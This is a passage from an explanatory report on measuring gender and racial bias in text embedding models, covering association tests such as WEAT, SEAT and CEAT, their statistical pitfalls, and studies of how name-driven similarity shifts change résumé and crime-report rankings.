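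The sign of the score can also depend on the word pair. In Cohere's model, "lawyer" and "accountant" were closer to "man" than to "woman", but closer to "girl" than to "boy". The size of the scores varied even more, from a range of about 0.04 in Voyage AI's model to about 0.7 in the Darmstadt model. Rakivnenko and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how biased the models are. That interpretation is only partly justified, because some models' similarities all fall within a narrow band, where a small gap can still change a ranking.

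Better models don't seem to have fewer of these associations. Uriot (2024), in *On Debiasing Text Embeddings Through Context Injection*, compared 19 models on gender, age and wealth. The higher a model ranked on MTEB, the standard benchmark for text embeddings, the more closely its associations matched human ratings of stereotypes, with a correlation of 0.79. One reason may be that weaker models represent gender poorly, so tests detect less association in them. The embeddings also readily reflected an added statement that a person was a woman, but not one that the gender was unknown. Telling a model to assume nothing may therefore leave its default associations unchanged.

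### What later training adds

Many current text embedding models start from a large language model and inherit its associations. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) examined how Apertus-8B, a recent open model, completes a sentence about what a new graduate wants to become when only the first name changes. "Lawyer" was split almost evenly between female and male names. "Teacher" leaned 60% towards female names, and the vague word "professional" 69% towards male ones.

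Further training can change a model's overall gender balance without removing its associations between gender and particular occupations. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had four successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 write 9,600 stories about workers whose gender the prompt left open. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after fine-tuning on example answers, 2.77 times after training on preferred answers, and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. Secretaries were still overwhelmingly women, and carpenters were still overwhelmingly men.

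The fine-tuning data don't explain the increase. Feminine words outnumbered masculine ones by only 7.7%, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were masculine. Word counts in a fine-tuning set therefore don't reliably predict how it will change a model already trained on far more text.

OLMo 3 generates text, however, and an embedding model gets contrastive training instead. For one matching text with similarity s⁺ to the query and one non-matching text with similarity s⁻, the usual penalty is

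log(1 + e^((s⁻ − s⁺)/τ))

where τ is a small constant that sharpens the contrast. With τ = 0.05 and similarities of 0.70 and 0.65, the penalty is 0.31. Lowering the second similarity to 0.60 cuts it to 0.13. Anything that tells matching texts from the others helps to lower the penalty. If the passages that match questions about nursing mostly say "she", the pronoun helps too. Zhang and colleagues list web titles with their pages, questions with their answers, and social media posts with their comments among the common sources of pairs, so the habits that Ju and colleagues found on Reddit can enter a second time.

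Developers also have language models write training text. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that when models describe themselves as members of non-white groups, they often use words like "heritage" and "culture", and describe Black personas with "resilience" and "strength". Prompts that used names or an interview format reduced these patterns. When Ju and colleagues had Llama 2 rewrite Wikipedia, the already weak link between the share of women in a job and mentions of gender became weaker. Neither team trained an embedding model on the machine-written text, so the effect on vectors is an inference.

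### Knowledge or prejudice

If an embedding associates "nurse" with "she" exactly as strongly as employment figures justify, some would call that association knowledge. Caliskan and colleagues described associations that match the real distribution of gender across careers as "veridical", meaning true to fact. Garg and colleagues could trace women's entry into the workforce only because the vectors reflected it, and a model without such information would describe society less accurately.

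The same argument applies to guesses about individuals. Cao and Banaji (2016), in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, imagine Jonathan and Elizabeth, one a doctor and the other a nurse. If women make up 90% of nurses and 40% of doctors, the odds that Jonathan is the doctor are 0.6 × 0.9 to 0.4 × 0.1, a probability of 93%. Someone who refuses to use these figures and treats both as equally likely to be the doctor will be wrong much more often.

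Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, compares three true statements about nurses: they work in healthcare, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Working in healthcare is part of what the word "nurse" means, while the other two statements happen to be true at present. Nobody minds a guess based on blue work clothes, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. Word statistics record all three associations in the same way, so the norm that separates them has to come from elsewhere. Resnik concludes that harmful bias is unavoidable in language models as currently built, which is a broader claim than the example supports.

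Accuracy itself limits the first argument. If Jonathan's file contains a nursing licence, he is the nurse, and the base rate adds no information. As Cao and Banaji put it, facts about the individual make both base rates and fairness irrelevant. But a single vector for the file mixes the licence with the name, so the name can still affect the result even though the licence has settled the question. Cosine similarity also doesn't capture the direction of a statistic. Most nurses are women but few women are nurses, and the cosine between "nurse" and "woman" is the same in either order.

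Cases are harder when an applicant's file leaves real doubt. Group figures can then improve the average guess, so the objection to using them has to be moral or legal. *Statistically inaccurate and morally unfair judgments via base rate intrusion* accepts that base rates make judgements more accurate but notes that using them can be illegal, citing the 2011 Test-Achats case, in which the EU's highest court ruled against setting insurance premiums by sex. Defending the associations in the vectors as accurate seems reasonable for a historian who studies a society through its texts, but the defence is much weaker for a system that ranks applicants, because their files usually state their qualifications and the vectors only partly match the employment figures.

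## Measuring associations and checking whether the scores predict behaviour

The simplest score for a word's gender association is its projection on the gender direction, which in the toy space is −0.6 for "nurse" and 0.8 for "engineer". But a few projections can't show whether a pattern arose by chance from the researcher's choice of words, so the most widely used test compares sets of words.

### The association test

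Caliskan and colleagues introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in a 2017 *Science* paper, the final version of the preprint by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues published in 1998. In the IAT, a person sorts words as fast as possible, giving one response for flowers and pleasant words and another for insects and unpleasant words, then repeats the task with the pairings swapped. People are much faster when flowers are paired with pleasant words, and psychologists take the difference in response time as a sign of how closely the two ideas are linked in the mind.

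WEAT replaces response time with cosine similarity. It needs two equally large sets of target words, X and Y, such as names of flowers and of insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word w gets the score

s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

The test statistic S is the sum of these scores over X minus their sum over Y. The effect size expresses the gap between the two sets relative to the spread of the individual scores:

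d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all words in X and Y)

Its maximum is 2. A permutation test checks whether the gap could be due to chance. It pools the target words, divides them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recalculates S each time. The p-value is the share of divisions that give an S at least as high as the original.

In the toy space, let X be captain and engineer, Y be nurse and receptionist, A be "he" and B be "she". The scores are 1.2 for captain, 1.6 for engineer, −1.2 for nurse and −1.6 for receptionist. Each is twice the word's projection, because he − she has length 2. The means are 1.4 and −1.4, and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the effect size is 2.8 / 1.41, or 1.98. (This uses the population formula, which divides by four. Dividing by three instead gives 1.71.)

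The effect size is almost at its maximum, but the result isn't statistically significant. Four words can be split into a first and a second pair in only six ways, so p can't be lower than 1/6. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 possible splits, and p can be as low as 0.00008. The formula in both versions of the paper counts only splits with a strictly higher S, which would give a p-value of 0 for the toy example. The accompanying text uses "or greater", which is safer.

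### What the test found in web text

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words from the web, using the psychologists' word lists. They replicated every IAT result they tried.

| Target words | Attribute words | Effect size in people (participants) | Effect size in GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 (32) | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 (32) | 1.53 |
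| European-American, African-American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 (26) | 1.41 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 (39,000) | 1.81 |
| Maths, arts | Male, female terms | 0.82 (28,000) | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 1.47 (91) | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 1.01 (135) | 1.38 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 (43,000) | 1.21 |

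The two columns of effect sizes aren't comparable because, as Caliskan and colleagues stress, the "subjects" of their test are words, not people. The effect size of 1.81 for careers and families therefore doesn't show that web text is more sexist than the 39,000 people who took the online test.

Two further tests used names from a hiring experiment. Economists had sent nearly 5,000 résumés to employers, changing only the names, and found that applicants with European-American names were 50% more likely to be invited to an interview. In GloVe, the European-American names were also closer to pleasant words than the African-American names were. Caliskan and colleagues take this as support for the view that implicit bias helps explain the employers' choices. The support is rather indirect, because the tests use closeness to pleasant words as a proxy for interview invitations.

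They also compared the vectors with official statistics. For each of 50 occupations, they divided s(w, A, B) by the standard deviation of the word's cosines with all the attribute words. The result correlated at 0.90 with the share of women in the occupation in 2015 US labour data. For 50 first names that both men and women use, the correlation with the share of women among people with that name in the 1990 census was 0.84.

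A correlation of 0.90 corresponds to an r² of 0.81, far above the 0.499 that Garg and colleagues found with vectors from Google News. The two studies used different vectors, scores and lists of occupations. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues kept only occupations that they could reduce to a single word, for example by shortening "chemical engineer" to "engineer". The choice of vectors probably matters less than the other differences, because the gender scores of occupations in GloVe and in the Google News vectors had a correlation of 0.88.

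### What can distort a score

WEAT compares two sets of words, so a large effect size can come from one set alone or from both. If "nurse" and "receptionist" in the toy space both scored 0, the effect size would still be 1.96, even though only the other two words would have any gender association. Reporting each set's average score separately shows which set is responsible.

The effect size also does not show how large the gaps are. If the four words had projections of only ±0.06 and ±0.08, every score would shrink tenfold, but the effect size would stay at 1.98. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) point out in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* that in the extreme case of one target word on each side, the standard deviation is always half the difference between the two scores, so the effect size is always 2 or −2, however similar the words are.

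They used this to produce absurd results. "Door" came out as more male than "curtain" when the attribute words were "masculine" and "feminine", but as more female when they were "man" and "woman". They report both results as highly significant, with a p-value of 0, but only because they used the strict formula. Two words can be divided in only two ways, so p can't be lower than 0.5 under the safer rule. The reversal is still a good reason to distrust tests with very short lists and to report the raw differences in cosine next to the effect size.

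Longer lists also have problems. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected word lists, called seeds, from earlier studies. They found that researchers often reuse seeds in new settings, although social biases and linguistic quirks in the seeds can affect the measurement. They recommend documenting and evaluating seeds before relying on them.

The long list of unpleasant words in the original tests includes "jail" and "poverty", so the test on racial names may reflect the unequal circumstances of Black Americans as well as attitudes towards them. A shorter list, with words such as "agony" and "nasty", omits "jail" and "poverty". With the names from the hiring experiment, the effect size was 1.50 on the long list and 1.28 on the short one, so such circumstances don't explain most of the association.

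Seed words are harder to choose when a test is translated. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that an existing Spanish version of WEAT kept names such as "Amy", which are rare in Spanish-speaking communities and sound upper-class there. Most of its nouns for science and the arts were also grammatically feminine, and nouns of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors whatever they mean. The researchers rebuilt the lists with adjectives that have masculine and feminine forms, such as *científico* and *científica*.

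Word frequency distorts the score because frequent words tend to have longer vectors. Suppose a target word of length 1 has a dot product of 2 with each of two attribute words, whose vectors have lengths 4 and 5. In an idealised word2vec model, equal dot products mean that the target word is equally associated with both. But its cosines with them are 0.5 and 0.4, so its WEAT score is not zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that, in this model, a neutral word gets a score of zero only if the two attribute words are equally common. The frequencies of "man" and "woman" are close enough in most texts, but those of pleasant and unpleasant words may not be.

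They conclude that WEAT systematically overestimates bias, but this proof does not establish that. In the same example, dot products of 2 and 2.5 would both give a cosine of 0.5, and a real preference would disappear. Unequal frequencies can therefore hide an association as well as create one.

Their alternative is the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a word w and a defining pair x and y, it is

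RIPA(w) = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

RIPA is the projection score computed on vectors at their original lengths. With several defining pairs, the direction is the main one that their difference vectors share. If word2vec reproduced its co-occurrence statistics perfectly, RIPA would be proportional to the logarithm of p(w|x) / p(w|y), where p(w|x) is the probability of finding w near x. Ethayarajh and colleagues could therefore calculate how gendered each word was in the text and compare that with its association in the trained vectors. The table gives the average absolute association in Wikipedia.

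| Words | In the text | In the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 164 words gendered by definition, such as "queen" | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| 68 stereotyped words, such as "nurse" | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 200 other words picked at random | 0.125 | 0.119 |

Training strengthened the gender associations of stereotyped words and left ordinary words about as gendered as before. "Nurse" moved from −0.190 to −1.047, where negative values are feminine, while "doctor" moved in the opposite direction, from −0.135 to −0.059. The association probably grew stronger because "nurse" and "woman" appear with many of the same words, which draws their vectors together. Converting text to vectors relies on two estimated constants, but they are the same for every word and can hardly explain why only some groups changed.

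RIPA should also depend less on the choice of defining pair, because king–queen and man–woman would give nearly the same direction if analogies held exactly. But analogies hold only roughly in real vectors, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note that all intrinsic measures are sensitive to word lists.

RIPA has no significance test. Whether an association arose by chance depends on how often the words occurred together in the training text, which the vectors don't record. This also limits WEAT's p-value, which accounts for the choice of target words but not for how much text the association is based on.

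Other intrinsic scores avoid attribute words almost entirely, for example by counting how many of a word's nearest neighbours lean towards the same gender.

### Sentences and contexts

In a language model, a word's vector depends on the sentence it appears in, so researchers have to choose sentences as well as words. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), May, Wang and colleagues put the WEAT words into bland templates, such as "This is Katie." and "There is love.", and ran the test on the vectors of the whole sentences. They called this the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). Other researchers have extended this approach to images.

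May and colleagues tested seven models, from a plain average of GloVe vectors to BERT, which was then new. The newer models seemed much less biased. For male and female names with career and family words, the effect size was 1.74 for averaged GloVe vectors and 0.08 for BERT. For names associated with different racial groups with pleasant and unpleasant words, the effect sizes were 0.52 and 0.05.

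May and colleagues warn against this reading, because the test "can detect presence of bias, but not its absence". In their own experiments, when they entered single words without a template, the language models BERT, ELMo and GPT showed no significant link even between flowers and pleasantness. If the test can miss such a familiar association, it could easily miss a racial one.

The p-values were also inconsistent between the maths and science tests, which should give similar results because both contrast a technical field with the arts. For BERT, the p-values were 0.00001 for maths and 0.14 for science, while for GPT they were 0.89 and 0.0001. May and colleagues suggest that the templates are less neutral to the models than they look, or that cosine similarity is a poor measure for these vectors. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) also describes erratic SEAT results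 for BERT when the templates contain more context.

Using sentences made new tests possible. May and colleagues found the stereotype of the angry Black woman in several older models. They also looked for a double bind from earlier psychological research, in which people rate women in male-dominated jobs as less likeable if they clearly succeed and less competent if their success is ambiguous. After they corrected for the number of tests, the only sign of it was a link between women's names and incompetence in templates that didn't mention a job.

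Several methods can reduce the influence of templates. *Mind Your Bias* (2022), a review of these methods, describes a version that keeps the template but uses only the vector of the word of interest. Instead of measuring distances, another method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to words in a blank.

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, dropped templates. They give an example of why context matters. When a sentence was about what men or women excel in, BERT filled in "science" for men and "sports" for women, but when it was about what a man or a woman is known for, BERT filled in "wit" for both.

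Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) takes the WEAT words from real sentences, sampled from 500 million Reddit comments. Different sentences give different vectors for the same word, so repeated sampling produces a whole range of effect sizes. CEAT combines them into a weighted average:

combined effect = Σ vᵢ dᵢ / Σ vᵢ, with vᵢ = 1 / (Vᵢ + T)

Here dᵢ is the effect size from sample i, Vᵢ is the variance within that sample, and T is the variance between samples. Precise samples get more weight, but T keeps any one of them from dominating.

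With this method, Guo and Caliskan found that every bias they tested was significant in all four language models, including BERT, where SEAT had detected little. ELMo had the largest effects overall, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. The strongest associations concerned people who belong to two disadvantaged groups, such as African-American and Mexican-American women.

With so many samples, the combined figure can be significant even when the average effect is small, so the spread of effect sizes is often more informative. The vectors also depend partly on the Reddit sentences. Many comments on woman-dominated jobs were derogatory in the study by Ju and colleagues, so a test on Reddit text may produce a different result from one on job advertisements.

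### Whether the scores predict what a system does

WEAT began as a way to show that human associations are present in text. Researchers later used it to measure how biased a system would be, a shift that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues call "a somewhat muddy logical journey". They counted 34 conference papers since January 2020 that used WEAT or SEAT, and knew of none that had checked whether lowering the score makes systems fairer.

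For their own check, they built systems for two tasks. The first, coreference resolution, is working out whom a pronoun refers to. In the sentence "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" is the physician, and a system should do just as well if the pronoun is "she". The bias score is the drop in performance when the pronoun contradicts the stereotype. The second was hate-speech detection in English and Spanish, where they compared performance on tweets aimed at different groups, including women and migrants. They measured precision, the share of the system's positive answers that are right, and recall, the share of true cases it finds.

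To obtain a range of WEAT scores, they trained word2vec and fastText vectors and deliberately made them more or less biased. (fastText builds its vectors from fragments of words.) One method deleted sentences that either fitted or contradicted a stereotype, removing up to 5% of the training text. The other moved the finished vectors for pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" closer together or further apart. After each change, they measured WEAT again and retrained the system.

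If WEAT were a good predictor, the two measures should have risen and fallen together in every test. They were moderately correlated for coreference with word2vec, but not with fastText. For English hate speech detection, they had no overall relationship. Recall gaps rose with WEAT when the vectors had been modified after training, but fell as WEAT rose when the training text had been modified. The Spanish results showed no consistent pattern for women or for migrants.

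Even before any modification, precision in English with fastText vectors was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women, while with word2vec vectors it was 4 points higher for hate speech aimed at women.

One of the WEAT tests concerns maths and the arts, while the coreference sentences concern jobs, which is the mismatch Katô and Miyao objected to. They took new word lists from the test data of each task, generated 45 sets of vectors with different degrees of bias, and compared the results with those from the original lists. The table gives the range of correlations between WEAT and the performance gaps, across both kinds of vectors and all performance measures.

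| Task | Matched word lists | Original WEAT lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

Matching the lists changed the result greatly for coreference but only slightly for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because the tasks differ. The coreference test checks whether a system links a particular job to a particular pronoun, which is close to what WEAT measures. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech, so the vectors of single words matter less. Another intrinsic measure, which trains a small classifier on the attribute words, had somewhat lower correlations than WEAT's on coreference, at 0.56 to 0.67, and no higher ones on hate speech.

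In the coreference tests, all the vectors were variants that the researchers had altered by moving or rebalancing much the same words that they then tested. The high correlations therefore show that a large enough change to those words' vectors affects the system's output, but not that WEAT could rank embedding models from different companies by how fairly they would behave.

A WEAT score of zero does not guarantee unbiased behaviour either. When WEAT was zero on the matched lists, the coreference system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was still about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences. Some of this gap may come from the system's own training text, which it learns from in addition to the vectors. Katô and Miyao therefore advise against replacing the coreference test with WEAT, even where the two agree most closely.

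Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider WEAT useful for studying bias in human writing itself. They say engineers can either find a combination of word lists, vectors and task in which the score demonstrably predicts the outcome, or test the finished system. Testing the finished system is usually simpler, because finding such a combination requires testing finished systems anyway.

### Newer evidence from language models

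Research on language models has also produced mixed results. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which the link was weak for models fine-tuned for a task and stronger for models only given instructions in a prompt. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes part of the disagreement to mismatched measures, much as Katô and Miyao do for static embeddings. Its experiments use the same measure before and after a model is adapted to a task, and show that biases in the pre-trained model can carry over.

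Most tests of the newest models use prompts, because companies rarely give access to the models' internal vectors. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) had seven models match words to names. Straattaal is a way of speaking that developed among young people of different ethnic backgrounds in Dutch cities. All seven models linked its words to names associated with a migration background. The link was minimal in Qwen3-30B and strongest in larger, newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. When the prompt named the language varieties and ethnic groups, the larger models' scores approached the maximum.

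Such associations don't necessarily affect decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested both associations and decisions in eight recent models, using Chilean surnames that signal social class. To measure associations, the study had each model distribute 100 points among outcomes such as attending a more or less prestigious university. Elite surnames received between 6 and 62 more points for high status than common surnames did. Because elite surnames are also rarer, the study included rare surnames that don't signal class. Elite surnames scored higher than these in every model.

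The models then rated applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. The profiles were identical except for the surname. In five of the eight models, the difference between elite and common surnames was practically zero, within a tenth of a standard deviation. The other three results were imprecise or borderline, with no consistent advantage for elite surnames. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62 points, but the surname had essentially no effect on its ratings.

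Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.201, which is far from significant. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, it was 0.065. The correlations are low partly because the decisions hardly varied with the surname, which left little for any score to predict. Eight models are also too few to rule out a real relationship. The profiles gave clear evidence on four relevant criteria, so surnames might matter more when a profile contains less information.

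The result is encouraging for language models that read an application and rate it, but it doesn't carry over easily to embedding search. A language model can disregard a surname it has processed. Four of the eight models never inferred status from a surname when they were allowed to decline, although all four had favoured the elite names when forced to answer. A system that ranks profiles by cosine similarity has no step where it could disregard the name, because the name is already mixed into the profile's vector. The equivalent experiment would be to change the name in a profile and record how far its rank moves.

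## How a small distance changes who is selected

A name on a profile moves the profile's vector slightly closer to some job descriptions and slightly further from others. Most search systems keep only the profiles with the highest similarity scores, so even a tiny shift can change who is selected.

### The cut

Dense retrieval sorts the stored documents by their cosine similarity to the query and returns the first k. Suppose a recruiter asks for two candidates, and the best three score 0.712, 0.711 and 0.710. The third candidate misses the shortlist by 0.001 and is excluded just like someone who scored 0.2. Elsewhere in the list, a score can shift by 0.01 and may not change who is selected.

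A simple model shows how such near misses add up. Two equally large groups of applicants have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and the system selects the top 10% of all applicants. If the groups have the same average, it selects 10% of each. Now let group A's average be 0.1 standard deviations higher than group B's, so that the averages lie at 0.05 and −0.05. The cut-off c has to satisfy

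½ × [P(Z > c − 0.05) + P(Z > c + 0.05)] = 0.10

where Z is a standard normal variable. The solution is c = 1.283, which gives selection rates of 10.9% for group A and 9.1% for group B. The table shows the two rates for other gaps and cuts.

| Gap in standard deviations | Top 50% | Top 10% | Top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.0% and 48.0% | 10.9% and 9.1% | 1.13% and 0.87% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% and 40.1% | 14.2% and 5.8% | 1.59% and 0.41% |

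A gap of 0.1 is hard to notice in the scores, since a random member of group A outscores a random member of group B only 52.8% of the time. But the relative difference in selection rates grows as the cutoff gets stricter. *National Origin Discrimination in Deep-Learning-Powered Automated Resume Screening* (Li, Li and Lu, 2023) measures fairness by dividing the lowest group's selection rate by the highest group's. For a gap of 0.1, this ratio is 0.92 when the top half is selected, 0.84 for the top tenth and 0.77 for the top hundredth.

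Real scores need not be normal, and then the average gap can be a poor guide. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, had ten language models score résumés and simulated many rounds of selection with a fixed number of places. The difference between two groups' average scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with the difference between their selection rates. A measure based on order did much better, at 0.86. It takes all pairs with one candidate from each group, and subtracts the share of pairs that the second group wins from the share that the first group wins. (In the example above, that is 52.8% − 47.2%, or 0.056.)

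The résumé scores were strongly skewed, with extreme outliers. On an essay-grading task with more balanced scores, the average gap (correlation 0.89) worked almost as well as the order-based measure (0.94). These models scored each résumé directly rather than comparing embeddings, but a cutoff works the same way on any score.

### Names on résumés

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested embedding search much as economists test employers for bias, by changing only the name on a résumé. They took 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from public collections, covering nine occupations. They used three embedding models to rank the résumés, E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral. All three are based on the same language model, Mistral-7B, and SFR is a further-trained version of E5, so their results are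 not independent.

The study used 120 first names, all paired with the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a White American. The main experiment used 80 of them, 20 each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Wilson and Caliskan chose White names about 5.5 times as common in web text as the Black men's names, to match the ratio of White to Black people in the US. The other 40 were White names about as common as the Black men's.

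Each résumé entered the pool once under each of the 80 names. For every job description, the system selected the 10% of entries from the same occupation with the highest cosine similarity to the description. If names made no difference, each group would supply an equal share of the selected entries. A chi-square test compared the actual counts with these expected ones for each combination of three models and nine occupations, giving 27 tests per comparison. The table shows how often each group had a statistically significant advantage.

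| Comparison | First group preferred | Second group preferred | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, Black | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male, female | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White male, White female | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| White female, Black female | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black female, Black male | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White male, Black male | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White, Black (equally common names) | 22.2% | 51.9% | 25.9% |
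| White, Black (name and job title only) | 62.9% | 33.3% | 3.8% |

Black men fared worst, even though male names had an advantage overall. Men's names had a small advantage among White names, but women's names had a large one among Black names. The preferences also didn't follow employment figures. Some tests favoured women's names for engineers, although only 15.4% of the engineers in that category are women. Wilson and Caliskan therefore attribute the pattern to a general preference for White and male names as the default, rather than to stereotypes about particular jobs.

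Nearly all of these percentages correspond to whole numbers of tests out of 27. For example, 51.9% is 14 tests. The 8.6% is an exception, since it falls between two tests (7.4%) and three (11.1%). It matches 7 out of 81, so it may combine three different cut-offs, but the paper describes only 27 tests with a 10% cut. The 85.1% matches 23 out of 27, apart from rounding, so the error hardly matters for the conclusion.

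The 85.1% is the share of tests that favored White applicants, and a more serious risk is reading it as their share of the places. With enough data, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. The 133 résumés and 99 job descriptions for accountants and auditors produce about 105,000 selected entries. If the test pools them all, as the total of 27 tests implies, a split of 50.5% to 49.5% would count as a preference.

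Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed this effect of pooling in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, where they applied the same kind of test to four commercial embedding models. On average, 3.66% of tests were significant when each covered one job posting, and 30.68% when each covered a whole occupation. They attribute the increase mainly to the greater sensitivity of the pooled tests.

### What the frequency of a name explains

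When the White and Black names were about equally common, the result reversed. Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. This finding deserves as much weight as the 85.1% result because it comes from the same models, résumés and job descriptions. So the main result doesn't isolate the effect of race. Some of the advantage of White names probably comes from how often the models saw them in training.

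Frequency doesn't explain everything. According to the counts in the paper's appendix, the median Black woman's name on the list is only about a quarter as common as the median Black man's. If common names always did better, Black men's names should have been selected more often than Black women's, but they were selected less often in 18 of 27 tests. The equally common White names also differ in other ways. For example, Ethel, Mildred and Elmer suggest an older applicant.

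White names are more common on average in actual applicant pools, so the first set of names is closer to what Black applicants would experience, whatever the cause. The second set is more useful to an engineer who wants to find the cause and correct it. Neither set supports a general claim that embedding models prefer White applicants to equally qualified Black ones because of race.

Résumés that contained only a name and a job title produced significant racial differences in 26 of 27 tests, but the favored group varied between tests. Very short profiles are especially sensitive to names because the name makes up a larger share of the text.

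### Instability and direction

The name on a résumé can change who gets selected even if no group gains overall. Seshadri and colleagues took the résumés that ranked in the top five for a job posting, replaced the name on each with one suggesting a different gender or race, and ranked it again. On average, 45.75% fell out of the top five. Even when the cutoff was the top 100, more than 12% fell out with every model.

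The favoured group also depended on the model. White women were most often the largest group in the top 10% of résumés with Cohere's model, while White men were with Mistral's. Some changes unrelated to demographics had similar effects, including replacing a name with another from the same group, adding a few typing errors, and replacing line breaks with spaces. Much of the change in who is selected is therefore general instability, which is unfair to individual applicants but isn't evidence of a preference for one group.

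Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) separate the two effects in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*. They generated 4,019 freelancer profiles and gave 669 of them a twin that differed only in markers of grammatical gender, such as pronouns and the endings of job titles. They tested 11 embedding models in five languages, ranking each version of a profile against the same set of other profiles. They compared ranks instead of similarity scores because recruiters see a list with a cut-off, not the scores.

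In English and Dutch, whenever one twin reached the top ten for a project description, so did the other. The results were far less stable in French, Spanish and German, where many job titles have masculine and feminine forms. The small version of the E5 model never placed both French twins in the top ten. With the medium version, French twins were 525 places apart on average. Most of these gaps were too far down the list for a recruiter to notice, and nearly all the larger ones favoured the masculine version.

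A model can consistently favour one gender while changing the ranks very little. In English, the medium E5 model also favoured the masculine version almost every time the ranks differed, but the average difference was 0.41 places. A large version of Arctic Embed, the best model at finding suitable profiles, showed little preference for either gender in any language. Even so, in about a quarter of the French cases in which at least one twin made the top ten, only one did.

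Replacing a few pronouns is a much smaller change than replacing a name, and the models also differ. These differences may explain why the English result seems to conflict with the 45.75% that Seshadri and colleagues found.

The wording of a query can also affect the ranking. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, wrote left-leaning and right-leaning questions about the same news stories. All five embedding models returned more articles that matched the question's leaning. The models also ranked the correct doctor's answer lower when a health question was in African American Language, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. A keyword search did the same in both tests, but in the embedding models most of the gap remained after Tang and colleagues accounted for vocabulary.

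### Race in crime reports

Police databases are a harder case, because a search determines whose record an investigator reads. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Embedding Models*, Dutta (2026) used a language model to write 50 short incident reports: 20 on violent crime, 20 on property crime and 10 on neutral events, such as a witness coming forward. Each report had five versions, which described the person as White, Black, Asian or Hispanic, or mentioned no race. Dutta then used six embedding models to compare the reports with 20 queries that never mentioned race, such as "Who broke into a house?", making 10,800 comparisons in total.

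Adding "White" made no significant difference. "Black", "Asian" and "Hispanic" lowered the similarity in reports of both kinds of crime, so those reports would tend to appear further down the list. If the vectors simply linked non-white people with crime, these words would probably have raised the similarity instead. Dutta suggests that the models treat "White" as the default, so only the other words make a report look less relevant. An investigator who reads only the first results might see too many reports about White suspects.

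The effects were small, at most 0.068 standard deviations. In the threshold example, an effect of that size would give selection rates of 10.6% and 9.4%. The 0.068 figure probably understates the effect within a single model, because the calculation pools all six models and differences between them inflate the standard deviation.

The models' ranking depends heavily on the measure. In the table, the score gap is the difference between the highest and lowest average similarity among the five versions. Rank displacement is how many places a report moves, up or down, when a racial word is added. Both are averages for violent and property crime.

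| Model | Score gap | Rank displacement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ada-002 | 0.0043 | 7.44 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 0.0063 | 1.82 |
| Cohere embed-english-v3.0 | 0.0064 | 6.49 |
| multi-qa-mpnet | 0.0180 | 3.49 |
| all-MiniLM | 0.0193 | 6.24 |
| multi-qa-MiniLM | 0.0194 | 7.18 |

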